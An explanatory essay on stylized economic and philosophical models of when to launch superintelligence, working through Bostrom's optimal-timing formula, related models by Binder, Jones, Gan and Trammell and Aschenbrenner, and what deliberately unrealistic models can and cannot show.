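# Stylized decision models of AI timing: how to build, report and trust them

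## What is a stylized model of AI timing?

A stylized model of AI timing is a simple mathematical model used to find the best date for putting an advanced AI system into full use. Economists and philosophers build these models to study a single trade-off. Waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe by giving safety researchers more time to work on the system, but it also prolongs losses that the system might have prevented, such as deaths from disease and old age.

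In a stylized model, or toy model, the modeller deliberately leaves out most of the world and makes some assumptions known to be false, so that a few factors stand out. A timing model here is a stylized model whose output is when, or whether, to launch. Launch risk is the probability that launching on a given date causes the catastrophe. Treating the launch as a single event is itself a simplification. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) grants that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may instead arrive through a long run of small advances and deployments. He keeps the single event because it makes the trade-off easier to see, and he expects the lessons to carry over to messier cases.

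Bostrom compares the decision about when to launch AI to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the chance of a fatal heart attack on any one day is small, but it adds up. Surgery concentrates the risk into one afternoon, and if it succeeds, the patient gains many healthier years. The patient might also wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom contrasts this with the more common analogy of Russian roulette, in which a person who declines to play is perfectly safe. The surgery analogy is also slanted, because a patient consents to his own operation, whereas a launch exposes everyone to the risk at once, including people who would do better to wait. Bostrom finds that the old and the ill should generally prefer an earlier date than the young and healthy.

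### Why people build such models

A heart surgeon can consult the records of thousands of earlier operations, but there are no records of earlier launches, and a bad first launch might leave nobody to learn from it. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that risk assessment in general has to look forward, because checking afterwards is no use when one failure is irreversible. The inputs for a model are missing too, and according to the economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

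A modeler can still write down assumptions and work out what follows from them. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones uses simple models to show the economic forces at work. He acknowledges that he is not trying to give an exact answer, because the answer depends on quantities that nobody can determine precisely.

The question was also practical in 2026. In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if needed (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). By September, major developers had backed a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the most advanced work, though *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) described a mixed reaction among policymakers. Anyone who proposes or opposes a pause has some view of what extra time is worth, and building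 a timing model requires putting a number on it.

### The parts of a timing model

Every timing model needs five parts. The table sets them out for the heart patient and for the basic version of Bostrom's model.

| Part | The heart patient | Bostrom's basic model |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | As many years of life as possible | Expected remaining life-years of people alive today |
| Background hazard | Chance of a fatal heart attack while waiting | Death rate of 2.5 percent a year, or 40 years left on average |
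| Launch risk | Chance of dying in surgery, lower with a better surgeon | A starting risk that falls by a fixed proportion each year |
| Payoff after success | Many more years, in better health | Death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, or about 1,400 years left on average |
| Options | Operate now, later or never | Launch now, later or never |

The objective is the quantity the model maximizes, and moral assumptions enter the model through it. Two patients with the same heart condition and the same surgeon can rightly choose different dates for surgery if one wants to live as long as possible and the other wants above all to attend a daughter's wedding in the spring.

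The choice of objective also determines which background hazard the model needs. If the objective counts individual lives, the hazard is ordinary mortality. If it counts only humanity's survival, the hazard is extinction from causes other than the launch. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that puts the annual risk of human extinction from natural events below one in 870,000, which is more than 20,000 times smaller than Bostrom's 2.5 percent. Human-made dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, add to the natural risk, and there is no comparably long record of them.

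Launch risk must change with time, or there would be no safety reason to wait. In most models, it falls by a constant proportion each year, called the rate of safety progress. At 10 percent a year, a launch risk of 20 percent becomes 18 percent after one year and about 12 percent after five. Waiting reduces the risk only if people use the time to make AI safer, just as a patient gains from delaying an operation only if surgeons learn in the meantime. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) similarly rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of dice with fixed odds, because the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. A model in which risk falls smoothly with time represents all those choices with one number.

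The payoff is the benefit of a successful launch. For the patient, it is the years after recovery. It is mostly longer life in Bostrom's model and mostly higher consumption in Jones's.

The set of options in a model can change the meaning of its result. Bostrom first considers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. A successful launch gives each person 1,400 expected years, against 40 without it, so launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of universal death is below about 97 percent. Because this comparison leaves out later launches, it does not show that an immediate launch at 90 percent risk is better than a launch ten years later at 30 percent. Bostrom therefore adds later dates, and the recommended date then depends on how the yearly fall in launch risk compares with the yearly loss from waiting.

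### From a hazard rate to a probability

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. For an old car, this could be the chance that it breaks down for good this month, given that it still runs. A modeller can add up hazard rates over any length of time, but the sum is not a probability.

Take a catastrophe hazard of 0.01 a month, close to the cap of 1 percent per company that the AI Futures Project gives as an example. Gan works the figure through for one year. Twelve months at 0.01 give a cumulative hazard of 0.12. The probability of getting through the year is $e^{-0.12}$, or about 0.887, so the probability of catastrophe is

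$$1 - e^{-0.12} \approx 0.113,$$

about 11 percent. It falls short of 12 percent because the danger in December matters only if the world has come safely through the eleven months before.

The correction is small over a year but grows over longer periods. Jones considers a hazard of 1 percent a year for 40 years, which leaves a survival probability of $e^{-0.4}$, or about 0.67. The risk is about one in three, whereas simple addition would give 40 percent. A probability can also be converted into a hazard. Gan converts a 75 percent chance of catastrophe into a cumulative hazard of about 1.386, which is nearly 8 percent a month when spread evenly over 18 months.

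By the same arithmetic, a person facing Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent a year has a 22 percent chance of dying during a ten-year delay. The model applies this constant rate to everyone so that the average remaining life is 40 years. This is one of its knowingly false statements, since real death rates are low for most people and climb steeply with age. Bostrom also notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of a world population of just over eight billion. That is less than a third of the rate in the model. The constant rate simplifies the mathematics, but it makes the first years of waiting look deadlier than they are.

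### Discounting, curvature and whose interests count

A discount rate is how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. Someone who would rather have a holiday this summer than an identical one next summer, with both equally certain, is discounting. Bostrom's rate covers only this preference for sooner over later. It leaves out the chance of dying before the benefit arrives, because the background hazard already includes that chance and it would otherwise count twice. His middle value is 3 percent a year, at which a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as one now. Without discounting, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth 35 times as much as one of 40 years, but at 3 percent it is worth less than twice as much, by the formula in Bostrom's appendix.

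Utility curvature describes how fast extra units of something, such as years of life, lose value as a person has more of them. Bostrom's example is a coin flip in which heads doubles a person's remaining lifespan and tails means immediate death. The bet doesn't change a person's remaining lifespan on average, but few people would take it, because they value the years they could gain less than the years they could lose.

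Jones applies curvature to consumption, and his results show that the best plan can depend heavily on how strong the curvature is. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. With logarithmic utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the best plan is to run the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, but the chance of extinction is the one in three worked out above. With a somewhat stronger curvature, well-being has an upper limit, however much consumption grows. The best plan then lasts four and a half years and carries a 4 percent risk of extinction. Jones calls the two risk levels he tries "completely made up", so the contrast between the plans is more informative than either figure.

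The remaining moral choice is who counts. A person-affecting objective includes only effects on people who already exist. An impersonal objective also includes the value of future people, whose existence depends on what is done now. For example, a village choosing between repairing its clinic and planting oaks that take 150 years to mature would clearly choose the clinic if only the present villagers counted, but might choose the oaks if later villagers counted too. In a timing model, a person-affecting objective makes the deaths of living people during a delay a central concern, while an impersonal one gives most of the weight to extinction, which would prevent all later generations from existing. Bostrom uses a person-affecting objective and leaves the impersonal one for later work. He notes that under an impersonal objective even very long delays can, in theory, be best if they reduce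 the risk of extinction.

### What the main models ask

In a 2021 model that Bostrom describes as minimalist, Damon Binder asks how long to hold back superintelligence when every year of waiting exposes humanity to other dangers. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, the published version of the 2023 paper, asks under what conditions rapid AI progress should continue or stop. Bostrom asks which launch date is best for people now alive. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly danger and a limit on delay without knowing how productive safety research is.

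Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether faster technological development raises or lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. Their answer depends on the distinction between state hazard, which accrues with time spent at a level of capability, and step hazard, which accrues with each advance to a new level. Gan compares state hazard to the danger of each day spent high on a mountain, and step hazard to the danger of each stretch climbed. A slower party spends more days exposed but climbs the same stretches. In a newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimizing rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may well be high.

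Only Binder's and Bostrom's models give an actual launch date. Jones's gives a length of time to keep a risky technology running, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's gives a speed, and Gan's shows whether two promises are compatible. A reader who hears that several models "favour going faster" should therefore check that they were built to answer the same question.

### Timing models and forecasts

A timing model calculates the best time to start using an AI capability, whereas a forecast estimates when the capability will arrive. The two can give different years without contradicting each other. If a forecaster expects the capability in 2030 and a timing model gives 2032 as the best launch date, the model's result implies a two-year pause between arrival and launch.

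Stylized timing models often use forecasts as inputs. Bostrom's fuller model splits the time to launch into the years until the technology is ready and any deliberate pause after that. In one version, he takes the first part as given, at 0, 5, 10 or 20 years, and solves only for the pause. Gan likewise assumes that AI, at full speed, would need 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually every mental task. The AI Futures Model, a forecast of how fast capabilities will advance, gives medians of 9 to 18 months for the same transition. But its 90th percentiles, as Gan reports them, range from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so a timing model that uses a single figure leaves out most of the forecasters' uncertainty.

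A forecast can also be checked against events more directly than a recommended date can. In 2030 everyone will be able to see whether the capability has arrived. If a launch in 2032 goes well, that alone will not show whether the risk was 2 percent or 30 percent, or whether 2035 would have been better. A recommended date also assumes that someone can choose it. Bostrom points out that no one fully controls when superintelligence arrives, and that attempts to change the date may have other effects, some of them harmful. He therefore says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

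## How does the simplest timing model turn assumptions into a date?

The simplest timing model that produces a date needs four numbers: the death rate before a launch, the death rate after a successful one, the launch risk today, and how fast safety research lowers that risk. Bostrom first builds the model without a choice of launch date, then adds that choice. The algebra takes about a page, and anyone who has followed it can check the published results or try other numbers.

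### Launching now or never

The launch-or-never comparison sets 40 remaining years of life without superintelligence against 1,400 with it. Bostrom gets the 40 by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding the result. The 1,400 comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is between 0.05 and 0.08 percent a year. At 0.07 percent, people would live another $1/0.0007$ years on average, or about 1,400.

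Let $x$ be the probability that an immediate launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400} \approx 0.971.$$

At a risk of 96 percent, life expectancy after the decision to launch is $0.04 \times 1400$, or 56 years. That is more than 40, even though everyone dies in 24 cases out of 25, because life expectancy in the remaining case is 1400 years.

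The general condition replaces the two life expectancies with death rates. Under a constant hazard, average remaining life is one divided by the hazard, so it is $1/m_0$ before a launch and $1/m_1$ after a successful one. Bostrom also gives each year of life a quality weight, $q_0$ before and $q_1$ after. Launching is better when $(1-x)\,q_1/m_1$ exceeds $q_0/m_0$, which rearranges to

$$x < 1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}.$$

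If life after a launch is twice as good as life now, the limit rises from 97.1 to 98.6 percent. The length of the new life matters much more. If a launch would raise remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit is 33 percent if life stays as good as it is now and 67 percent if it becomes twice as good.

Besides later launch dates, this comparison leaves out how the deaths are distributed across people. Bostrom notes that $x$ can also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch kills. A reader commenting on the online version of Bostrom's paper concluded that a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years scores the same as a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. The reader argued that most people would find the first deal abhorrent, and that anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the second is worse, since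 it may leave no survivors. Bostrom replied that the comparison shows only that life expectancy goes up, not that such a risk is acceptable, and that it ignores both distribution and the falling value of extra years. This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it also means that nobody should quote the 97 percent figure as a tolerable level of risk.

### Adding a date

For the second step, Bostrom lets launch risk fall over time. If it starts at $p_0$ and falls by a fraction $g$ each year, it can be written as

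$$p(t)=p_0\,e^{-rt}, \qquad r=-\ln(1-g).$$

The rate $r$ is the continuous version of the yearly fall, so a fall of 10 percent a year gives an $r$ of about 0.1054. The death rate is constant at $m_0 = 1/40 = 0.025$ before launch and at $m_1 = 1/1400 \approx 0.000714$ after a successful launch.

A person's expected remaining years, if the launch takes place at time $t$, are then

$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\,\bigl(1-p(t)\bigr)\,\frac{1}{m_1}.$$

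The first term is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. It is a little less than $t$ because some people die before then. The second term is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by life expectancy after a successful launch.

Suppose the starting risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Launching immediately gives an expected 700 years, which is half of 1,400. After a ten-year wait, a person has a 78 percent chance of being alive and the launch has an 83 percent chance of success. Multiplying 1,400 years by both chances gives about 900 years, and the wait adds almost nine more. Waiting ten years is therefore much better than launching now, but a different wait might be better still.

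To find the best date, differentiate $E(t)$. The first term contributes $e^{-m_0t}$. The second contributes a loss, because fewer people are alive to benefit, and a gain, because launch risk changes at the rate $-rp$. Collecting the terms gives

$$E'(t)=\frac{e^{-m_0t}}{m_1}\Bigl[\,m_1-m_0(1-p)+rp\,\Bigr].$$

The factor in front is always positive, so the sign of the bracket determines whether more waiting helps. In the bracket, $m_1$ represents the life a person enjoys during the extra wait, $m_0(1-p)$ the chance of dying just before a launch that would have worked, and $rp$ the fall in launch risk. When the launch risk $p$ is 50 percent, another year of waiting would, at the current rates, add about 74 years of life expectancy through safety and one year of ordinary life, but lose 17.5 years through deaths before launch, so waiting is clearly better. As $p$ falls, the safety gain shrinks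 because there is less risk left to remove, and the loss grows because a launch is more likely to succeed.

The best moment comes when gain and loss are equal. Setting the bracket to zero gives $p\,(m_0+r)=m_0-m_1$, and so

$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}.$$

This is the risk threshold: above it, waiting raises life expectancy, and below it, waiting lowers it. Because launch risk only falls in this model, it crosses the threshold once at most, and the crossing is a maximum. Setting $p_0e^{-rt}$ equal to $p^*$ and solving for $t$ gives the launch date in Bostrom's appendix:

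$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0}{p^*}\right)=\frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right).$$

If the starting risk is already below the threshold, the logarithm is negative and the best date is today.

### The threshold and the starting risk

With 10 percent yearly safety progress, the threshold is

$$p^*=\frac{0.025-0.000714}{0.025+0.1054}\approx 0.186,$$

or 18.6 percent. A starting risk of 20 percent is only just above this, and takes about eight months to fall to it. A starting risk of 50 percent takes 9.4 years, and one of 95 percent takes 15.5 years.

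The starting risk $p_0$ does not appear in the formula for the threshold. Suppose two people accept the same death rates and the same rate of safety progress, but one puts today's risk at 50 percent and the other at 95 percent. Both would launch when the risk falls to 18.6 percent, and they disagree only about how long that will take. If progress cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, doubling the estimate of today's risk adds about 6.6 years to the wait, as long as both estimates are above the threshold.

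Repeating the calculation a year later gives the same launch date, because launch risk has fallen in the meantime. Someone who starts at 50 percent risk and recalculates after a year starts from 45 percent and gets a wait of 8.4 years, one year less than before. This answers a reader who asked, under Bostrom's paper, whether the model would prescribe the same delay every year and so postpone the launch forever, if people alive next year also have 40 years left on average.

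The formula can also be used to check published numbers. For a starting risk of 95 percent and safety progress of 1 percent a year, Bostrom's table of best delays lists 14.3 years, the same as the neighbouring entry for 80 percent. A reader who programmed the model found that the figure should be about 31.4 years, and the formula above confirms this. The error doesn't affect the paper's argument, but a policymaker who relied on that entry would get a date 17 years too early.

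### How much the exact date matters

The best launch date can be much better than nearby dates or barely better. For a starting risk of 20 percent, an immediate launch gives 1,120 years of life expectancy. Waiting the recommended eight months adds less than one year, so the model gives an exact date but almost no reason to prefer waiting to launching immediately.

With a starting risk of 50 percent, the same pattern holds over a wider range of launch dates. The best wait is 9.4 years, which gives a life expectancy of about 910 years. Launching after either 5 or 15 years gives about 875 years, just under 4 percent less. But the chance that the launch kills everyone is 30 percent after 5 years and 10 percent after 15, so a small consideration left out of the objective could easily decide between two plans that score the same in the model.

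The reader who found the misprint tested one such consideration by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their maximum life expectancy to make things safer for future generations. With a 20 percent starting risk and 10 percent yearly progress, they would still expect 1,008 years of life, but the wait would grow from eight months to 11 years. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, which is good advice because the curve is so flat that a modest change in life expectancy can move the date by years.

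### Why fast and slow safety progress both favour an early launch

Faster safety research can shorten or lengthen the best wait, depending on the starting risk. The table gives the threshold for several rates of progress, along with the best wait for starting risks of 20 and 50 percent.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk threshold | Best wait from 20% risk | Best wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
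| None | 97.1% | None | None |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 12 months |

When progress is slow, the launch happens early because waiting reduces the risk too little. If progress cuts the risk by 1 percent a year, a one-year delay from a starting risk of 50 percent lowers it by only half a percentage point. That adds about seven years of life expectancy, but deaths during the year take away 17.5. The people in the model therefore accept a 50 percent chance of death rather than wait.

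When progress is fast, the threshold is very low, but risk reaches it quickly. If research removes 90 percent of the remaining risk each year, a risk of 50 percent falls to 5 percent in one year and to 0.5 percent in two. After about 20 months, the remaining risk is so small that further research cannot make up for the deaths that occur during the delay.

The longest waits lie in between. For a starting risk of 50 percent, the formula gives an immediate launch at any rate of progress below about 2.3 percent a year. Above that, the best wait grows until it peaks at 9.6 years, when progress is about 7.6 percent a year, and then it shrinks again. A recommendation to launch soon can therefore rest on great confidence in safety research or on almost none, and the launch risk people accept is completely different in the two cases. Anyone who hears such a recommendation should ask for the rate of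 progress behind it. (Everything here assumes that the rate stays constant, which real research need not do.)

The top row of the table assumes no safety progress, so $r$ is zero and the threshold becomes $1-m_1/m_0$, or 97.1 percent. This matches the launch-or-never comparison, which is the special case of the timing model where waiting brings no safety progress. If safety progress is 10 percent a year, the highest risk at which an immediate launch is best drops to 18.6 percent.

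### How much the size of the prize matters

Of the four inputs, the 1,400 years looks the most arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed in a reply to a reader that he had chosen it somewhat arbitrarily. The reader had suggested that a lifespan of a million or a billion years would make an immediate launch best for all but extreme settings. The formula shows that this is wrong. As life after launch grows without limit, $m_1$ goes to zero and the threshold rises only to

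$$\frac{m_0}{m_0+r},$$

which is 19.2 percent at 10 percent yearly progress, compared with 18.6 percent for a life of 1,400 years. The best wait from a starting risk of 50 percent falls from 9.4 years to 9.1. A bigger prize raises the cost of dying before the launch, but it raises the cost of a failed launch in the same proportion, so the balance between them hardly moves.

Improving the quality of life after launch can move the best launch date only as far as lengthening that life can. Once life after launch is good enough or long enough, the years before it hardly matter, and the remaining problem is to survive until launch and through it. Bostrom points out that even if life after launch were 10,000 times better, waiting would still be best in some cases.

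A smaller prize changes the result more. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the threshold would drop to 6.4 percent, and the best wait from a starting risk of 20 percent would grow from eight months to almost 11 years. The model therefore has to assume that superintelligence would extend life greatly, but it doesn't have to specify whether by a thousand years or a million.

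### When only the long-term future counts

The ceiling $m_0/(m_0+r)$ is also the risk threshold in Binder's model, which came five years earlier. In that model, a launch leads either to a lasting good future for humanity or to extinction, and the objective is instead to make the good future as likely as possible. The model gives no weight to years of life enjoyed before the launch, because the long-term future is so much larger. Here $m_0$ is the yearly hazard of human extinction from causes other than the launch.

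The chance of reaching the good future by launching at time $t$ is the chance that humanity survives until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds:

$$W(t)=e^{-m_0t}\,\bigl(1-p_0e^{-rt}\bigr).$$

Differentiating gives

$$W'(t)=e^{-m_0t}\,\bigl[\,rp-m_0(1-p)\,\bigr].$$

This is the earlier bracket without $m_1$, the term for life enjoyed during the wait. Setting it to zero gives

$$p^*=\frac{m_0}{m_0+r}.$$

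Bostrom describes this optimum as the point where the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. This rate is the proportional growth in the chance of success, $rp/(1-p)$, which is easy to confuse with $r$, the yearly fall in launch risk. When launch risk is already low, even a rapid fall in it adds little to the chance of success.

If the extinction hazard is 0.1 percent a year and safety progress cuts the remaining AI risk by 10 percent a year, the threshold is $0.001/(0.001+0.1054)$, or just under 1 percent. A starting risk of 20 percent takes 29 years to fall to that level. Humanity has an almost 3 percent chance of dying out from other causes during those years, but waiting still raises the overall chance of a good future from 80 to 96 percent.

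In Bostrom's model, the same starting risk and rate of research gave a wait of eight months. Nearly all of the difference comes from the hazard rate. His death rate of 2.5 percent a year is 25 times the extinction hazard of 0.1 percent, and the algebra does not determine which a planner should use.

The 0.1 percent hazard is only an illustration, and the threshold is very sensitive to it. When the hazard is small, halving it roughly halves the acceptable risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a ceiling of one in 870,000 a year for the risk from natural disasters. If that were the only other hazard, the threshold would be about one in 92,000, and the wait from a starting risk of 20 percent would be about 93 years. A government that saw a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in war, and counted such destruction as the end of everything it valued, would launch at a risk of 8.7 percent.

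Waiting forever is never optimal in this model if the hazard is constant and above zero, however small, because humanity is certain to die out eventually if it never launches. With no safety progress, the threshold is 100 percent, so a launch with any chance of success is better than holding back. The limit in Bostrom's model is slightly lower, at 97.1 percent, because people who never launch still get their 40 years.

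## What can a deliberately unrealistic model show?

Bostrom's and Binder's formulas follow necessarily from their assumptions, but several of those assumptions, such as a single launch and a constant rate of safety progress, are simplifications or plainly false. Philosophers, economists and biologists have long argued over what such models can teach, and the answer depends largely on the model's purpose. An unrealistic model can refute a general claim quite easily. Using one to show which quantities matter, or the direction of an effect, is harder, and using one to recommend a date is much harder.

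### Caricatures and imaginary worlds

*Economic Models* (Gibbard and Varian, 1978) describes a model as a story with a mathematical structure, used to answer a question about what would happen if the story were true. The paper distinguishes approximations from caricatures. In an approximation, the modeller distorts as little as possible and hopes that nearly true assumptions will give a nearly true conclusion. A caricature exaggerates one feature on purpose. One of the paper's examples is Michael Spence's model of education, in which college does nothing to make workers more productive. Spence did not believe this, but he assumed it to isolate another reason why employers ask for degrees, which is that people who get them tend to be good at the job.

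Timing models mix approximation and caricature. Bostrom approximates remaining life as 40 years, based on population figures, but caricatures the launch of AI as a single event that either kills everyone or gives everyone the health of a 20-year-old.

*Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) examines Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation. Schelling has the reader scatter two kinds of coin over a grid of 64 squares, leaving some empty. If fewer than a third of a coin's neighbours are of its own kind, the reader moves it to the nearest empty square where at least a third are. The coins soon form sharply separated blocks, even though no coin needs more than a third of its neighbours to match. Sugden points out that nobody could arrive at this model by starting with a real city and removing complications. Schelling invented a world, and applying its lesson to real cities takes an inductive leap.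 People make a similar leap when they see segregation in Baltimore and Detroit and expect to find it in Cleveland. Sugden thinks the leap is safer when the invented world could have been real, as the events in a good novel could have been.

The basic timing model is weak by this standard. Its planner can hold back every AI developer in the world for a decade but has no influence over the speed of safety research. A government strong enough to impose that delay could presumably influence safety research too.

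Even a believable model may show only how something could happen. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) compares Schelling's board with a model of the solar system that contains only the Sun and one planet. Astronomers can use Newtonian mechanics to add the other planets and calculate how far the simple orbit is from the true one. Schelling's board has no such theory behind it, so the paper concludes that the board explains how segregation could arise, without establishing how it did in Chicago or Detroit. Timing models mostly share this limitation. Modelers can use life tables to correct a constant death rate, but no established theory describes how a year of research changes launch risk.

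Fumagalli (2015) argues in *No Learning from Minimal Models* that we can learn nothing about a real target from a deliberately unrealistic model unless we add information about that target. How much information we need depends on the claim we want to make.

### Refuting a claim about what must happen

One counterexample disproves a claim that something must always happen or never can, so a very simple model may be enough. Schelling thought his board could discredit ideas that begin with "It stands to reason that". In Bostrom's model, for example, a rise in yearly safety progress from 1 to 10 percent can delay the best launch by years. This refutes the claim that faster safety research always brings the best launch date forward, even though the model's death rates are unrealistic, because the claim allowed no exceptions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly find that faster technological development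 can lower the chance of catastrophe, which refutes the claim that speed always adds danger.

To refute a claim, the model only has to be consistent and describe a case the claim covers. A narrower claim is harder to refute. If someone says faster research would bring the date forward in the world as it is, a critic using the same counterexample has to show that safety research really is as slow as 1 percent a year. The counterexample also does not show how likely such a case is.

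### Finding which quantities matter

Economists often ask which assumptions in a model are "doing the work", as Sugden puts it. One way to find out is to change an input and see how much the result changes. In Bostrom's model, with a starting risk of 50 percent and 10 percent yearly progress, making life after launch endless hardly changes the best launch date, but halving the death rate before launch lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 15.3 years. A team with a month to improve the inputs would therefore do better to work on the death rate before launch than on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years after it.

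This use requires realistic ranges for the inputs, because a quantity can matter in one range and not in another. For example, the length of life after launch matters much more if success would give people only decades of life. The model's structure also has to be roughly right and include the quantity in question. Bostrom's basic model can't show whether the spread of ages in the population matters, because everyone in it has the same death rate.

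### Giving the direction of an effect

A claim about the direction of an effect is weaker than a claim about its size, so it can hold even when more of the model's assumptions are false. Bostrom's claim that the old and the ill should generally prefer an earlier launch is a good test case. In his basic model, a higher death rate makes the best launch date earlier, but this result might depend on his convenient assumption that risk falls by a fixed proportion each year.

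To check, let launch risk $p(t)$ follow any path at all. For someone alive at time $t$, the gain from launching $d$ years later instead of at once is

$$\frac{1-e^{-m_0d}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0d}\,\frac{1-p(t+d)}{m_1}-\frac{1-p(t)}{m_1}.$$

The first term is the life the person can expect during the wait, and the second is the value of the later launch, allowing for the chance of dying before it. Both shrink as the death rate $m_0$ rises, while the last term, the value of launching at once, stays the same. Any wait is therefore worth less to a person with a higher death rate, so that person's best launch date cannot be later than the best date for someone with a lower death rate. This conclusion does not depend on how launch risk changes over time.

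Bostrom's claim holds for any path of risk, but it requires $m_1$ to be the same for everyone, which means that a successful launch has to restore the old to the same health as the young. If superintelligence could prevent ageing but not reverse it, an 85-year-old would run the risk of a launch for little gain, and might want a later date than her granddaughter or no launch at all.

Some results about the direction of an effect are less secure than they look. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), by the ecologist Richard Levins, discusses a theorem that species able to multiply faster have smaller average populations. Biologists had derived it from two different sets of equations, but in both, the growth rate also determined how fast a population crashed when it grew too large, although nobody had intended it to. Adding some extra predation to the simpler equation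 could reverse the result, and Levins called the theorem fragile.

### Recommending a number

To recommend a date, a modeller needs an approximation in Gibbard and Varian's sense. Every assumption that affects the date has to be close enough to the truth to keep the error within what the user can tolerate. Otherwise, a result such as "launch in 9.4 years" has been shown only for the imaginary world the model describes.

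Bostrom's basic model does not meet this standard, and changing one assumption is enough to show it. Like the growth rate in Levins's example, the death rate of 2.5 percent does two jobs. It sets average remaining life at 40 years, which is about right, and it also sets the share of people who die in the coming year, which is more than three times too high. Suppose instead that everyone dies on their 80th birthday and that today's population is spread evenly over the ages from 0 to 80. Average remaining life is still 40 years, but only 1.25 percent of people die in the first year. For a launch within the next 80 years, life expectancy becomes

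$$E(t)=t-\frac{t^2}{160}+\Bigl(1-\frac{t}{80}\Bigr)\bigl(1-p(t)\bigr)\cdot 1400.$$

With 10 percent yearly progress, changing the description of mortality lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 13.6 if the starting risk is 50 percent, and from eight months to almost six years if it is 20 percent. Both descriptions are false and both give the same average of 40 years, so a reader who checked only that average would not know that the launch date could move so far. Under both, a higher starting risk still means a later launch.

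### Levins's trade-off

Levins concluded that modellers cannot maximize generality, realism and precision all at once. He estimated that making every part of an ecological model realistic might take 100 simultaneous equations with hundreds of parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Even good computers could not solve the equations, and a solution would be too complicated to mean anything to a reader.

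Levins described three strategies, each giving up one of these aims. Many fishery biologists gave up generality and made exact predictions for particular populations. Physicists who moved into ecology tended to give up realism and wrote general equations with exact solutions. Levins himself gave up precision. He knew only whether his curves rose or fell, and he drew comparative conclusions, such as that one environment favours more specialized species than another.

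Bostrom's formula produces an exact date for any inputs, but it is not realistic. The argument about the old and the ill holds for any path of risk, but it is not precise enough to yield a date. A detailed model of one company's next system would not be general, and nobody yet has the data to estimate the system's launch risk.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that some changes to a model, such as adding a variable, can improve all three qualities together. In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (Levins, 1993), Levins agrees that a poor model can improve in every respect, but maintains that all three qualities cannot be maximized together. Once the easy improvements are gone, more of one quality usually means less of another. He asks why anyone would stop adding terms if they always helped. *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (Odenbaugh, 2003) also defends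 Levins, arguing that the trade-off is practical and comes from the limits of the people building the models. If so, the trade-off can change as tools improve. Faster computers have made many more equations solvable since 1966, but they have not provided measurements of launch risk.

Nguyen (2019) argues in *It's not a game* that a toy model can be as accurate as a complex one if people interpret it properly, because its claims are more general and less precise. For example, it can be true that higher death rates favour earlier launch dates even if "launch in 9.4 years" is badly wrong.

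### How to build one

A modeller should start with one question, because the question determines which simplifications are acceptable. Levins gives the example of early geneticists who assumed that natural selection had a constant strength. That assumption was realistic enough for studying whether weak selection could change a population, but useless for studying the effects of a changing environment. Similarly, a modeller can assume a single launch when asking whether people alive today could ever gain from waiting, but that assumption is no help to a company deciding whether to release a system in stages.

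The model should have only the parts needed to answer the question. Gibbard and Varian note that economists who want to study a new complication often build a new simple model around it instead of adding it to an old one, because readers must be able to grasp the explanation. Reutlinger and colleagues describe a model of unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 simulated people, based on detailed population data. It is much more realistic than Schelling's board, but they doubt that any researcher could understand it as a whole.

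Extra detail can make a model less realistic. As Levins observes, the statement that plants need nutrients is vague but true, whereas a model that lists only zinc and magnesium leaves out nitrogen and implies that it doesn't matter. A timing model with one background hazard for all other causes of extinction is like the general statement about nutrients. If the modeller replaces that hazard with separate terms for nuclear war and pandemics, the risk from every unlisted danger is set to zero.

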